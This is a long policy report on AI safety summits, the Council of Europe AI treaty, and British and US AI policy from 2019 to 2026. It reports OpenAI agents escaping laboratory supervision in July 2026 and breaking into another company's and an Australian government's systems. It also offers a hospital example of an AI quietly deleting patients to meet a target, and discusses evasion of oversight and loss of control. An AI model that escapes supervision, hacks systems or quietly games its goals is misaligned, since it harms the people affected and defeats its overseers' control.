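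### Did the promised outputs appear?

**The scientific report** is the clearest success among the summits' promises, though it does not oblige governments to use the evidence it gives them. The British government told Parliament that at Bletchley it had commissioned a "State of the Science" report under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped to found modern AI. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit. The first full International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. The United States withheld its support from the second edition.

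The ministers in Seoul had hoped for proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but the thresholds did not appear on schedule, and the Paris statement sets none.

**The network of AI safety institutes** still exists but has changed. The UK government said the leaders in Seoul wanted the institutes to share information about models, monitor accidents and make their testing methods compatible. Britain and the United States had announced institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. Germany and Italy had endorsed the plan in Seoul but were not among the nine countries. Kenya was a member, though it had signed only the ministers' text.

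Members have since run joint exercises in which several institutes give the same model the same tests and compare the results. This is useful because two laboratories can get different scores from one model if they phrase the questions differently or test in another language. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name.

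The companies' commitments are harder to judge. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, each company that signed in Seoul was supposed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit that explained how it would measure the risks of its frontier models. More companies had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20, and 12 of the 20 had published a framework by late 2025.

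Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, scored those twelve frameworks in December 2025. They drew 65 criteria from how industries with dangerous equipment manage risk, and grouped them under four headings: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who in the company is responsible. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

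In nearly all the frameworks, the companies did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, and they did not search systematically for dangers that nobody had yet thought of. They also generally did not specify the level of capability at which they would pause development. Without that level, it is hard to show that a company has broken the promise made in Seoul.

SaferAI's scores rate what the companies wrote, not what they did, so a company with careful engineers but a poor document would look worse than it is. The criteria are also stricter than anything the companies agreed to in Seoul, so a low score is better evidence of a weak plan than of a broken promise. The eight companies without a framework more clearly fell short, since publishing one was part of the agreement.

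### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. A country that signs is bound by the treaty only once it has ratified it, usually with its parliament's approval, and the treaty has come into force.

The Council of Europe began studying the idea of a convention in 2019, before ChatGPT and the first summit, so the convention should not be credited to the speeches of 2023. The Council's 46 member states negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

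The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence: 15 of the Council's member states, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Ten signed on the first day. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit closed. Albania signed most recently, in June 2026.

By 23 October 2026 only the EU had ratified, on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If the last required ratification came on 31 December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

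#### What it covers

Countries that join the Council of Europe treaty must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide for oversight of AI systems, assess the risks before and during use, and give people a way to complain when a system seriously affects their rights. Where appropriate, they must also require tests before a system is first used. Each country must consider whether to ban some uses.

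The rules for other private companies are looser. Each country must address the risks they pose, but it can either apply the treaty's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles directly, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would meet the obligation through its existing AI Act.

The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) wholly or partly excludes three kinds of activity. It does not cover matters of national defence. Countries need not apply its rules to AI that protects their national security, although they must still respect international law. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

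The research exemption matters most for loss of control, because an AI system may first escape supervision inside a laboratory, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The treaty would normally not cover a company's tests of an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that a test which ended with the hacking of another company had the potential to interfere with people's rights, and so was not exempt. But nobody would know that until after the break-out, when the rule could no longer prevent it. The treaty also has no provision specifically on loss of control. Its drafters were thinking mainly of discrimination, surveillance and unfair official decisions.

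Lawyers have criticised the exemptions and the vague wording. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the national security clause as a blanket exemption that applies to any kind of body doing the work, so a private contractor could fall outside the rules as easily as an intelligence agency. SecurityWeek quoted Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who found the principles "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubted anyone could enforce them.

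The enforcement provisions partly support that doubt. Countries must report within two years of joining on what they have done, and must have an independent body check compliance at home. They are to settle disputes with each other by negotiation, and there is no special court. But the treaty is firmer than any summit text because a country cannot opt out of individual articles, apart from a limited reservation for federal states.

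### Signatures by country

The table covers the treaty and the declarations from Bletchley to Paris. "Through the EU" means that the EU signed and the country did not sign separately. This is the case for France, Italy, Spain and Malta on the treaty, and the EU's ratification commits them in the areas that EU law covers.

South Korea, Brazil and China did not help draft the convention, so they cannot sign it. Once it is in force, the Council of Europe may invite them to join, but only if every country already bound by it agrees.

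| Country | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, leaders, 2024 | Seoul, ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused | Signed September 2024 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused | Signed September 2024 |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the EU |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the EU |
| Spain | Yes | Through the EU | Yes | Yes | Through the EU |
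| Israel | Yes | No | Yes | No | Signed September 2024 |
| Malta | Through the EU | Through the EU | Through the EU | Yes | Through the EU |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cannot sign |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed February 2025 |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | Yes | Cannot sign |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Cannot sign |

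## The United Kingdom: from Johnson's 2019 speech to Burnham's call for human control

Technology has been a main theme of at least three British speeches in the General Debate, by Boris Johnson in 2019, Oliver Dowden in 2023 and Andy Burnham in 2026. Johnson joked about killer machines. Dowden told the Assembly that people might lose control of AI. Burnham alluded to the danger in New York and described it plainly to a committee of MPs in London ten weeks later. Britain had five prime ministers in those years. Funding for AI safety, and the institute that spends it, have continued through two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party, but Labour has not produced the AI law it promised in 2024.

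### Johnson's speech and the London summit

Johnson spoke late in the evening of 24 September 2019. Earlier that day the Supreme Court had ruled that the suspension of Parliament was unlawful, and opposition MPs wanted him to resign. Delegates in a largely deserted hall responded with laughs and baffled looks, according to Dawn's *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019). CNN (2019) called the speech "at times rambling".

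Most of Johnson's *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (2019) was about surveillance. Near the start, he said that people had controlled the tools that earlier scientific revolutions gave them, but that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age". The next lines show that he was worried about who holds information on whom, rather than about loss of control. They describe Google learning people's thoughts, a smart speaker that spies on its owner and a vast cloud of personal data. He also asked whether machines alone should decide who gets a mortgage or an operation, and warned of "digital authoritarianism", in which governments censor private messages as people type them.

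Later in the speech, Johnson said AI might bring helpful robots to care for the old or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future", and synthetic biology might repair livers or put limbless chickens on the table. He then mocked the people who had feared the speed of Stephenson's Rocket in 1829, attacked anti-vaccine campaigners and said he was "profoundly optimistic" about technology. Under the rule used to classify the 2023 speeches, this one would count as misuse and benefits, but not as loss of control.

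Johnson ended by proposing that countries agree "a common set of global principles" for emerging technology and come to London the following year to start work on them. ITPro's *Boris Johnson summons world leaders for tech summit* gave the date as 2020. The summit did not meet that year, when the pandemic stopped most international gatherings.

The nearest thing to the summit Johnson had proposed in New York was the "inaugural" Future Tech Forum, which the government held on 29 and 30 November 2021, according to the UK government's *Future Tech Forum* (2021). Its 200 participants, some at the Science Museum in London and others online, included technology executives, officials, academics and campaigners. Nadine Dorries, then the Digital Secretary, opened it and, in *Future Tech Forum*, called it the first major summit she had hosted in the job. The forum was in London, as Johnson had proposed,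 and covered roughly the same subject. But in the *Future Tech Forum Chair's Report*, the digital ministry (DCMS) described it as a commitment from Britain's 2021 presidency of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, so it may owe little to Johnson's invitation. At best, it was a smaller substitute held about a year late.

### Dowden and Sunak in 2023

Rishi Sunak did not attend the 2023 General Debate, and his deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, spoke in his place on 22 September (Wingate, *AI advances outstripping global regulation, Oliver Dowden to warn at UN*, 2023). Dowden briefly addressed the earthquake in Morocco, the floods in Libya and the war in Ukraine, then spent the rest of the speech on AI.

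In the text that the United Nations published, Dowden began with what AI might do for energy, crops and medicine, then described harms that people were already causing with it, such as breaking into bank accounts and fooling voters with fake videos. He then turned to "agentic" frontier AI, meaning systems that act on their own to reach a goal. He said many people argued that even its creators could not explain or predict its actions. He concluded that the main risks would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives".

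Suppose a hospital puts an AI system in charge of its waiting list. If a hacker makes the system turn patients away, that is misuse. If the system cancels an operation because two patients have the same name, that is an accident, or misadventure. If managers tell it to shorten the list and it does so by quietly deleting patients from it, that is misalignment, because the system has not been attacked or broken but is following its instruction in a way no one wanted. This becomes loss of control only if the staff find out and cannot stop it.

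Dowden said the coming Bletchley summit would look at threats to biosecurity, cyberattacks and "the danger of losing control of the machines themselves". He answered anyone who thought this was science fiction by quoting the statement on extinction that AI experts had signed in May, and he said governments would ignore "this expert consensus" at their citizens' peril. "Consensus" was too strong a word, because although hundreds of experts had signed, others disagreed, as Sunak acknowledged a few weeks later.

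Dowden wanted governments to write rules while the technology developed, instead of afterwards as they had with earlier inventions, and he said technology companies must not "mark their own homework". He did not ask anyone to slow down, because he did not believe governments could "hold back the tide". The Independent presented the speech as Britain's pitch to lead the international response.

Sunak gave his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit. It was probably the first speech in which a British prime minister seriously warned of losing control of AI. He put this last in a list of dangers, after biological weapons, terrorism and fraud, and limited it to "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He said that people did not need to lose sleep over it and that some experts thought it would never happen, but that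 leaders had a duty to act because the developers themselves were warning about it.

Sunak was much more cautious about regulation than Dowden had been five weeks earlier. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would first learn to test the models itself.

### From taskforce to AI Security Institute

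The testing work began before Dowden's speech, so the speech cannot have caused it. In April 2023, five months earlier, the government had announced £100 million for the team that became the Frontier AI Taskforce. By September the taskforce had brought in Yoshua Bengio, the American AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its staff were learning to red-team AI models, which means deliberately attacking them to find out what harm they could do.

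Dowden told the Assembly that the taskforce should become a permanent institution. Five weeks later, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at the Royal Society, and it opened the following month. That is a short time to plan a public body, so Dowden was probably previewing a decision that ministers had nearly made. Even so, his speech accurately indicated what the government was about to do.

Sunak said the £100 million for the taskforce was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. In the same speech he mentioned almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers, neither of which counts as safety spending. The government also promised to keep funding the institute at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

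In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit at which Britain had refused to sign the declaration, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on crime and national security, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Despite the new name, its staff kept working on loss of control over AI, as a letter from its director to the prime minister showed in November 2026.

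### The bill that Labour promised

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Two weeks later, the government set out its legislative plans in the King's Speech. It had softened the promise, saying only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these companies, and its list of bills for the session included no AI bill. It then postponed the law repeatedly and had still not introduced a bill when Keir Starmer left office in July 2026.

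Starmer's government talked about AI mainly as a source of growth. Starmer wanted to "mainline" it into the nation's veins, a phrase later recalled with some distaste in a Computer Weekly opinion piece. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, estimated that AI could save the justice ministry 240,000 days of paperwork a year, about a year's work for a thousand staff. In the passage on risks in his speech at the OpenAI Frontiers Conference, Lammy asked where British data was going and who controlled it.

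Liz Kendall, who followed Kyle as technology secretary, sounded more urgent. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, she said that the abilities of AI models were now doubling every four months instead of every eight, and that five companies controlled 70% of the world's computing power for AI, up from about 60% a year earlier. By "control" she meant ownership. Her remark that people must shape AI and "not just be shaped by it" is closer to a warning, but it is as vague as President Biden's similar line in 2023.

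Policy did not closely follow speeches under Starmer. Ministers spoke less about losing control of AI than Dowden and Sunak had, and they put off the promised law, but they kept the institute. This is most likely because it is easier to keep an organisation that already has staff, a budget and useful access to companies' models than to pass a new law, which would take ministers' time in Parliament and risk a quarrel with those companies and with Washington.

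### Burnham's first speech at the UN

Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Manchester, became prime minister on 20 July 2026. Shortly before he took office, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not treat AI as a priority in itself. By then, the Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic, had alarmed AI specialists in other countries.

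Two months later, on the evening of 22 September, Burnham gave his first speech to the General Assembly, and AI was one of its main subjects. Burnham's *PM speech at UNGA* (2026) opens with Brexit, defence and Russian disinformation. Burnham then offered Britain as an "honest broker" between the powers that build frontier AI, and said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek "a single set of global principles and standards". Johnson had proposed nearly the same thing at the General Assembly seven years before.

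Burnham, speaking to the Assembly as prime minister in 2026, was less clear about the danger of losing control of AI than Dowden had been as deputy prime minister in 2023. Stan's (2026) *'Rise to this moment'* quotes him as saying, "We've all heard the warnings, which we must heed." Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* explained that these were warnings by industry insiders about a threat to humanity's existence. Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect essential infrastructure, without giving details, and a new centre to counter disinformation. Both measures deal with misuse.

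That week Burnham also declined to sign a declaration, organised by Finland and Norway, that called for AI to remain under human control, as Wingate reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (2026). More than twenty countries backed it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, said Britain should have joined them. He thought the government wanted to stay in step with Washington, partly because the AI Security Institute has special access to American models. Donald Trump had told the same Assembly a few hours earlier that the United States rejected global control of AI. Burnham said the G20 plan would take in proposals like Norway's.

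In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government could not agree on how far domestic AI rules should go or which risks they should cover.

### The warning of 30 November

Burnham's strongest statement came on 30 November, in evidence to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister a few times a year. He said that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and that people might not fully understand the changes or be sure of controlling them, as Self reported in *Burnham* (2026). In this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better one, which builds a better one still, until people contribute little or nothing. Burnham said the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and that countries should agree on one principle,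 that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

This fits the definition of loss of control. In 2023 Sunak had treated that risk as an unlikely extreme that nobody needed to lose sleep over, but in 2026 Burnham considered it near enough to ask other countries to act urgently.

The advice behind it came from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, who had written to Burnham the day before. They said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up the work. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. They also warned that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it had begun.

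Burnham had other reasons to speak out. In the exchange transcribed in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he said the AI laboratories themselves had told him that somebody needed to intervene. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had also just been hit by a cyberattack, and Burnham thought the attackers had used AI. He said more AI-assisted attacks had reached the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

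Burnham's case mixed two dangers. One is the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, which were already happening. The other is recursive self-improvement without human control, which is a forecast, and the institute's experts stressed how unsure they were of it. An attack on a benefits ministry gives voters and MPs an immediate reason to care about AI, but it is weak evidence that anyone is about to lose control of an AI system.

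### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at its summit in November 2027. It would have four principles, or "guardrails":

- AI systems do what people want, and people can tell when a system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about them.
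- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the laboratories.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine and science, and stays out of the hands of people who would abuse it.

Only the first principle addresses loss of control, and it is also the hardest to carry out. Governments could already order companies to report incidents, because a company knows when it has had one. But nobody can yet guarantee that people could step in and stop a system much more capable than today's, so a country could sign up to this principle in good faith and have no way of keeping to it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted the institute's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations".

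Liam Byrne, a Labour MP on the committee, raised a difficulty with the second and third principles. He said Anthropic had recently blacked out much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would accept the new rules. Burnham replied that the leading companies, including Anthropic, were themselves worried about the lack of guardrails. That shows they want some rules, but not that they would accept an inspector who can publish what they want kept private.

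According to the UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute will publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. An advantage of the compact is that the G20 includes both the United States and China, where the leading developers are. But G20 leaders usually agree declarations, so the compact would probably create no legal duty, and any member that dislikes a sentence can hold out until the others weaken it.

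### Principles first, law later

When MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that the international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has set no timetable for a bill.

Parliament had been pushing the other way. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI law, with stricter duties for systems that pose greater risks. The government replied on 20 November that existing specialist regulators would continue to have a role. Byrne's committee published a report on AI safety in mid-November, and Byrne said that Burnham's four principles echoed it. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, went further than either committee by calling for a global treaty to pause work on super-intelligent AI.

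There are decent arguments for waiting. The leading developers work in several countries, and common principles would spare them from having to follow different rules in each. If Jones is right about the government's thinking, Britain might also lose the access to American models that its institute depends on if it acted alone.

The institute's letter argues that clear evidence of runaway progress may come only after it has started, so a government that waits for agreement risks legislating too late. At Kendall's figure of one doubling every four months, AI models would become eight times as capable, by whatever measure Kendall had in mind, in the twelve months between Burnham's evidence to MPs and the G20 summit of November 2027. Parliament would then still have to pass a bill. Burnham conceded part of this, telling MPs that governments might have to start on safeguards before the summit.

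The government has one relevant bill before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten the rules for services such as hospitals, power and water, extend them to data centres, and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers could use it to add further requirements, but Burnham acknowledged that it does not fully deal with AI. The bill would help a hospital survive an AI-assisted attack, but it would not stop a company from training a model that its engineers could no longer supervise.

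This table lists what Britain has done since 2023 under each form of follow-through.

| Form | What Britain did | Does it deal with loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £100 million for the taskforce, 2023 | Yes, among other risks |
| Money | £200 million at the last Spending Review and £500 million in the 2026 Budget | Partly; most of the stated uses are cyber defence |
| Public body | AI Safety Institute, 2023, now the AI Security Institute | Yes, among other risks |
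| Public body | Cabinet committee on AI, 2026, with Burnham as chair | Too early to tell |
| Signature | Bletchley and Seoul texts and the Council of Europe treaty, which Britain has not ratified | Bletchley and Seoul do; the treaty has no provision on it |
| Binding law | None on frontier AI | No |

The government said the £700 million in the second row would pay for testing frontier AI, for defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but it did not say how much would go to each. If most of it buys better defences for councils, Britain will have responded to a warning about machines escaping human control mainly by spending on protection against hackers. The Budget came before Burnham's evidence to the committee, so this money, like Sunak's taskforce, was already in place when he gave the warning.

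The Cabinet committee is the only new body to come with the warning of 30 November. It is a group of ministers who settle policy together. It has no laboratory or inspectors of its own, and the next prime minister could quickly abolish it. The institute has already survived a change of governing party. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, thanked the Conservative Sunak for founding it and called it "a global asset".

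None of this compels a company to do anything. Businesses that use AI must obey ordinary laws on data protection, equality and consumer rights, but no statute requires developers of frontier models to submit them for testing or to report when one escapes supervision. In 2023 Sunak said that companies had trusted Britain with privileged access to their models. Officials have since told them that Britain expects to see new models in full, and have threatened to legislate if they refuse.

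## The United States: Biden's promise to govern AI and Trump's rejection of global control

An American president spoke about AI in each General Debate from 2023 to 2026. Joe Biden, who spoke in 2023 and 2024, wanted countries to govern the technology together. Donald Trump spoke in 2025 and 2026, and in the second speech he told the Assembly that the United States rejected global control of AI. Domestic policy had changed earlier, when Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025. But the safety institute that Biden's government founded survived under another name, and three days after the 2026 speech Trump agreed with China on a channel for warnings about AI incidents.

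### Biden at the General Assembly

Biden spoke only briefly about AI in his UN speech on 19 September 2023. His line about people governing AI was vague, but he also made more specific promises. He said the United States was working on rules to make AI systems safe before companies released them to the public, and that he would work on the risks with other leaders, "including our competitors", which must have meant China above all.

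Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. In Lima in November 2024, two months before Biden left office, the two presidents affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting.

Biden said much more about AI on 24 September 2024, in his last speech to the Assembly. He expected more technological change in the next two to ten years than in the previous fifty. The dangers he named all involved misuse: deepfakes, disinformation, new pathogens and biological weapons. He asked how the international community should govern AI, and said there might be no greater test of the leaders present than how they dealt with it. He also said AI had to become more responsive to "our collective needs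 and values" as it became more powerful. That is close to alignment, but he did not say that people might lose control of AI.

### The order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, six weeks after the first speech and two days before the Bletchley summit. The White House had already said in July that it was working on an order, so the speech did not cause it.

An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, issued without a vote in Congress. To place duties on private companies, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies building the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training work and how they protected it from theft. They also had to report who held the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained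 model) and the results of their red-team tests.

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. Its examples were models that might help amateurs make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The last example describes loss of control more plainly than either of Biden's UN speeches did, and it came seven months before the ministers in Seoul used similar words.

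Officials needed a test that a company could apply before it knew what a model could do, so they based it on the amount of computation used in training. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, at about a fifth of that. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at full speed, such a cluster could reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, a little under twelve days.

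The order did not require companies to pass a test. Officials would learn of alarming red-team results, but the order gave them no power to stop the release. It fell well short of Biden's promise to the Assembly that AI would be safe before it reached the public.

### The institute and the resolution

Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency whose work includes weights and measures. Congress gave it $10 million for 2024, about a twelfth of what Britain had put into its AI taskforce.

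In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. These agreements came closer to Biden's promise than the order did, but they were voluntary. Committees in both houses of Congress approved bills that would have established the institute in law, but neither passed.

American diplomats also led the negotiations on the General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. Governments promised to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to help poorer countries benefit from it. The resolution covers only civilian AI and is not legally binding. Biden cited it in his speech that September as a start on "global rules of the road".

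### What Trump revoked, renamed and left alone

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked 78 Biden orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110, which was less than fifteen months old. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring the companies to report quarterly but had not finished it, so the reporting duty had no other legal basis. On 23 January, Trump signed an order directing officials to identify actions taken under Biden's order that hindered American "dominance" in AI, and to suspend, revise or cancel them.

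The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its voluntary agreements with companies and directed it to focus on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to guard American companies against "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments. That autumn it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that agents built on the most secure of them were, on average, twelve times as likely to obey malicious instructions as agents built on American models.

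The General Assembly resolution still stands, because one member cannot withdraw it, but it had lost its sponsor's enthusiasm.

A president can undo a predecessor's executive action with a signature, but whether that happens depends on what the new government wants. Like the duty on American companies, the institute had no statute behind it, yet it survived, as its British counterpart did after a change of government. Trump's officials had a use for a laboratory that could test Chinese models, but not for the duty. Countries that wrote their AI rules into law offer a test of how much a statute protects such rules, since a new leader there would need parliament's help to repeal them.

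The Trump government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems are "poorly understood". It recommended a research programme on how to interpret AI systems and keep them under control, but provided no money for it.

Some American states went further. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Trump objected to a patchwork of state rules, and in December 2025 he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the president needed the courts or Congress to block one.

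### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after the inauguration, Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He complained about the EU's rules on online platforms and personal data, and warned other governments against putting more pressure on American technology companies. He also promised that the administration would keep AI free of ideological bias and good for workers.

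Vance's speech is a reliable guide to American policy because it described decisions the government had already made. Trump had revoked Biden's order and signed his own before Vance spoke. The United States refused to sign the Paris statement the same day, which was consistent with those decisions.

### A proposal on biological weapons

On 23 September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". It was the most specific proposal about AI that an American president has put to the Assembly. He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. He also said that AI could be dangerous but could be put to tremendous use, and gave the verification system as an example.

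The convention has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no international inspectorate like the one for chemical weapons. Biological weapons are harder to police because making vaccines takes much the same equipment as making anthrax. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection scheme, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets. An American president's offer to lead on enforcement was therefore a real change.

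Trump did not explain how the system would work. AI could plausibly search satellite images, equipment sales and scientific papers for sites worth inspecting. Inspectors would still have to visit them, and the convention does not oblige any country to let them in. Other governments would also have to trust software that an American agency or company had presumably built.

Little seems to have come of this promise. More than a year later, no design, budget or draft treaty text is easy to find. The list of joint results that Trump and Xi settled in September 2026 included AI but not biological weapons. Diplomats may be working on the proposal in private, and talks on this convention have always been slow.

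### "Hoax" and "globalist scheme"

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly in New York that his government "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, adding, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He also said the country would watch the technology closely and keep its lead safely and responsibly, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*.

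Trump compared the warnings of AI safety advocates to warnings about climate change. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) pointed out that scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are causing climate change. The comparison therefore does little to support his argument. He could have said instead that experts are divided over whether AI could destroy humanity.

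Trump also thought people should call AI "super intelligence", Kovac (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*. Researchers use that term for a hypothetical system that outperforms people at nearly everything, but Trump uses it for all AI. An American official who talks about the risks of super intelligence, or "SI", may therefore mean only the risks of chatbots. Anyone who counts mentions of AI by searching speeches for "artificial intelligence" will also miss those that use the new name.

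Taken literally, Trump rejected a scheme to control AI worldwide. That would rule out a UN agency with inspectors or a treaty limiting what companies may build, but not an arrangement between two governments, which his officials were already negotiating. On the weekend before the speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed Chinese officials for a channel on AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described those discussions as part of trade consultations.

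### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), he urged Trump to agree to safeguards that would keep AI under human control, and Trump resisted. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. As of the afternoon of 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as having ended without a formal AI agreement.

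A few hours later, on Friday night, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list the next day, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two texts match almost word for word on AI. The countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. AI is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese list.

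The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but the Chinese ministry's text used "AI" throughout.

The channel might help if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into the network of a Chinese power company. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and have to decide whether it was an attack. A prompt call from Washington, explaining that the agent was out of control and how to block it, might stop them from retaliating. Bessent later said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". An escape like this was plausible after OpenAI's agents broke out in July and one got into an Australian government database. The channel might limit the damage after people lost control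 of an AI system, which is more than most of the summit declarations offer, though it would not keep such systems under control.

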